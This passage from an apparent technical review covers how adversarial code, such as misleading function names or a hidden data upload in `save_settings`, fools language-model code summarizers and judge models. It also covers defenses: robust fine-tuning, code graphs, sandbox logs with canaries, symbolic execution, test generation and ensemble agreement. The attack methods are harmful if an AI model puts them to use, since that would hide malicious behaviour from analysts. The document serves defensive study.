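If θ stands for the model's parameters, a temporary copy has the parameters

θ′ = θ − β∇L(θ; first half),

and the real model then moves to

θ − γ∇[sum of L(θ′; second half) over both levels].

The learning rates β and γ set the step sizes. The copy was already trained on some altered functions, so its loss on the others shows whether that training carried over. This is a form of *meta-learning*, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly.

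The researchers fine-tuned two small models on Python functions. These are the BLEU scores for DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Training | Original code | Function name replaced | All local names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on original code | 23.87 | 20.93 | 15.78 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all three versions | 24.39 | 22.28 | 21.22 |
| RoFTCodeSum | 24.94 | 23.18 | 22.39 |

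RoFTCodeSum gained 6.6 points on the least readable code, but 5.4 of them came from including altered functions in the training data. The meta-learning step added the other 1.2. Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

BLEU scores on original code also rose, by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder, though gains this small don't establish that more of the summaries are true. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the harder versions force the model to learn what the code does instead of relying on names. More training material can't fully explain the gains, because two other methods that used the same altered functions scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on original code.

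The improvement is clearer in one example, a function that creates a shared variable. After the function's names were replaced, the ordinarily trained model summarized it as "Function 1", while RoFTCodeSum returned "Create a shared variable from a numpy array".

A second curriculum, with five and then ten lines of dead code, had little room for improvement, because ten lines lowered the ordinarily trained DeepSeek-Coder's score by only 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-Coder trained with RoFTCodeSum scored slightly higher with the ten lines than without them (24.11 against 23.78), so differences of a few tenths are probably meaningless.

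### Giving the model a graph of the program

Changing the names in a program doesn't change its structure. In `save_settings`, the value of `settings` flows into `text`, which flows into both the file and the network request, whatever the programmer calls them. CGBridge, a system presented by Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, gives the model this structure as a graph. The nodes are pieces of the program, and the edges show which pieces contain others, which statements can follow others, and where each value goes.

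One network, trained on about 270,000 such graphs, turns the graph into numbers. A second network, the bridge, condenses these into 32 vectors, which the language model receives before the instruction and the code, much like extra words. The language model never changes, and training for summarization adjusts only the bridge.

The researchers then replaced function names and internal variables with random strings and had a judge model rate the summaries from 0 to 4. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

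| Version | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on text alone | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Graph written out in the prompt | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28% |
| CGBridge | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

The model with no further training lost only 2.5%, so fine-tuning on text seems to have created most of the weakness that CGBridge avoids. The contrast between 0.3% and 15.2% therefore overstates how much protection the graph provides. CGBridge scores half a point above the original model on renamed code, but it has nearly the same lead on code with its original names, so most of that lead comes from better summarizing in general. The poor result for the written-out graph also shows that access to the structure isn't enough if the model hasn't learned to use it.

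CGBridge doesn't remove names from the model's input either. The language model still receives the full code, and the graph's nodes contain text from that code.

### An attacker who responds to the training

Shen and colleagues found that a model can cope with uninformative names, such as random strings and placeholders, and still be misled by the false names an attacker chooses. Neither RoFTCodeSum nor CGBridge was tested against an attacker who could study the new model and look for names that mislead it.

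Štorek and colleagues retrained three small models that detect vulnerabilities and then attacked them again, using the search behind their XOXO attack both times. Before retraining, they searched for a renaming of each training function that fooled the model and added the renamed function to the training data. Where the search failed, they added the version that had left the model least confident.

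| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Queries before | Queries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.18% | 99.35% | 259 | 57 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.11% | 99.93% | 229 | 30 |
| CodeT5+ | 97.76% | 87.42% | 177 | 444 |

Only CodeT5+ became harder to attack, and the search still succeeded on most functions. The researchers say the other two models' apparent worsening may be due to chance. GraphCodeBERT had already been trained on data-flow graphs, so training on code structure did not protect it from an attacker who could make repeated attempts.

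These results give reason for caution about adversarial fine-tuning, but they don't measure how well sturdier summarizers would resist attack. The three models gave verdicts rather than summaries, and they were right only about 62% of the time on clean code. A direct test would run a similar search against RoFTCodeSum or CGBridge, reward names that hide a particular behaviour, and score the summaries with a checklist.

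### Comparing the summary with a record of what happened

A record of what a program does when it runs gives a defender evidence that doesn't depend on how a model reads the code. *Preflight* (2026) describes a system that installs and runs software packages in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted permissions. The system logs requests to the operating system, network traffic and changes to files. The raw logs are full of temporary paths and other noise, so the system reduces them to a short "fingerprint" that lists addresses contacted, sensitive settings read, lasting changes to files and programs started. *Preflight* uses fingerprints to compare versions of a package, but a defender could also check a summary against one.

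To check `save_settings`, a tester could call it in a sandbox with invented settings that include a unique value, known as a canary. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) uses canaries to confirm suspicions about malicious skills for AI agents. If a skill reads a planted file and the canary then turns up in an outgoing request, the skill has sent the data out. For the settings function, the comparison would look like this:

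| Observed operation | "Writes the settings to a file." | "Checks the settings for errors and reports the result." |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the canary to a file | Reported | Missing |
| Sends the canary to a remote address | Missing | Missing |

The second row shows the omission in both summaries. The log can't disprove the claim about checking for errors, because a check done in memory might not appear in it. A logged operation that is missing from the summary is proof of an omission, but an operation that appears only in the summary may still have happened.

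The log also can't show why something happened. A lenient scorer might accept the summary "Validates the settings with a remote service" because it mentions the remote service. The code is better evidence here because it shows that the function ignores the reply to its request, so it can't use the service to check whether the settings are valid.

A judge model could compare the list with the summary, but the list should use fixed descriptions such as "sends data to another computer", because raw logs contain file names, addresses and printed messages, all of which the attacker can write. The tester also needs to keep an AI agent's account of a run separate from the log. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which tests agent skills in a sandbox, treats the agent's own report as one source of evidence but not as proof that an action took place.

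### Behaviour that a test run misses

A run shows only what the function did that time. Suppose the attacker makes the upload happen only if the user has chosen a dark theme. A tester who makes up settings with a light theme would see the function only write a file.

*Symbolic execution* can find such conditions. It treats the settings as unknown, follows both branches and records what must be true for each one to run. A solver then looks for an input that meets those requirements, here settings with a dark theme, and the tester can run the program with it. The method is difficult to apply when there are many paths, and twenty independent conditions in a row create more than a million.

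Static analysis can list the upload without running anything, but it has gaps of its own:

| Where the upload is | Static list of calls | One test run |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | Listed | Observed |
| In a branch that never runs | Listed, although it never happens | Not observed |
| In a branch that needs a dark theme | Listed | Missed with a light theme |
| Behind a function name that the program assembles as it runs | Probably missed | Observed |

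*ReFEree*, which uses static analysis to check summaries for false statements, doesn't handle features such as choosing which function to call at run time in Python. These features made up 0.07% of the items in its benchmark and did no noticeable harm to its results. This suggests the gap matters little for ordinary code, but an attacker who knew about it could use such features on purpose.

Running the code would easily expose the familiar-pattern attack, because the faulty vowel check always receives the same input. A single run shows that `is_vowel("u")` returns `False` and that the function encrypts nothing. Bernstein and colleagues leave test runs and symbolic execution out of their threat model because symbolic execution takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale, while test runs need a prepared environment, code to call the program, and suitable inputs. Their success rates therefore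 apply to analysts who rely on a model's reading of the code.

Malware can also be hard to check against execution. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) reports that malware developers look for ways to detect sandboxes and suppress the malicious behaviour there. The paper's system repeatedly adjusts the sandbox to get around such checks, and it exposed behaviour in known malware families that ordinary runs had missed. The sandbox in *The Devil Wears Markdown* blocks dangerous actions, such as using real credentials or running unknown downloaded code. This protects the tester, but the log may not show what the program would have done after a blocked step.

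*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) calls a robust sandbox "engineering-heavy" and makes evidence from test runs optional in its system for vetting AI models and other downloads. A company that summarizes thousands of internal functions for documentation may reasonably decide that sandboxing each one takes too much work. A malware analyst has less to build if their organization already runs suspicious files in a sandbox.

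### Turning the summary back into tests or code

Other methods check whether the program matches its summary. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024), a model writes tests from a comment and the function's signature (its name and parameters), without access to the function's body. If the function fails the tests, the comment may be wrong.

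The test may also be wrong and cause a false alarm. To reduce these, *CASCADE* (2026) has a model write a second version of the function from the documentation, and reports a mismatch only if the existing function fails a test that the new version passes. Its dataset contains 71 mismatched and 814 matching pairs of code and documentation from open-source Java projects, so it covers ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate deception.

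Neither method is likely to catch an omission. Tests based on "Writes the settings to a file" would check that the file exists and pass. *TRUSTDESC* has the same limitation.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, compare whole programs. A model writes new code from the summary, and an automatic tool runs the old and new versions on a set T of generated inputs. The summary's correctness score is

(inputs in T on which both versions give the same output) / |T|.

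The full framework also scores summaries for conciseness, fluency and freedom from low-level detail. It agreed with annotations 90% of the time across all four qualities combined, so that figure doesn't measure how often the framework detects a false summary.

Code written from an incomplete summary should lack the behaviour the summary omits, so comparing programs can reveal the omission if the tool checks for that behaviour. `save_settings` returns nothing, so if the tool compares only returned values, a version without the upload would match on every input and the incomplete summary would get a perfect score. The tool would also have to compare files and network traffic.

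The new code isn't fully independent of the attacker, either, because the model receives the function's name, parameters and imported libraries along with the summary. The name `validate_settings` could mislead this model too, and the imported `requests` library could lead it to add an upload that isn't in the summary. When code can't run on its own, Dristi and Dwyer suggest measuring how similar the two versions look, which gives up the method's main advantage.

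### Comparing several summaries

Comparing summaries from different models is cheaper because nobody has to run the program. Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization*, do this for COBOL, an old business language whose programs often lack documentation. Three models summarize the same code. A judge model then compares the main summary with each of the other two, decides whether they agree, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The overall confidence is

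(u₁ + u₂) / 2,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two scores, and a score counts as zero if the judge finds disagreement. One full agreement and one disagreement give a confidence of 5, which would send the summary to a person for review. (The published formula also subtracts a penalty when both comparisons find disagreement. The average is already zero in that case, so the penalty never changes the result.)

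Agreement is good evidence only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If three models each omit an upload 10% of the time, independently, all three will omit it in only one case in a thousand. An attack can destroy that independence, because the same misleading name or altered routine often causes the same error in several models. Three summaries that repeat the attacker's false description would get a high confidence score. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated summaries from a single model, which can agree and still be wrong.

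Agreement can miss omissions, so Colombo and colleagues have another model read the code and rate from 1 to 5 how much of it the summary covers. This model's input also includes the attacker's names and comments, and a rating for the whole program could hide that the summary left out one important line.

The mutation test by Khatib and colleagues suggests a more specific check. For each file or network call on a static list, a defender could delete the call from a copy of the code and summarize the copy. If deleting `requests.post` from `save_settings` doesn't change the behaviour described in the summary, the original summary left out the upload.
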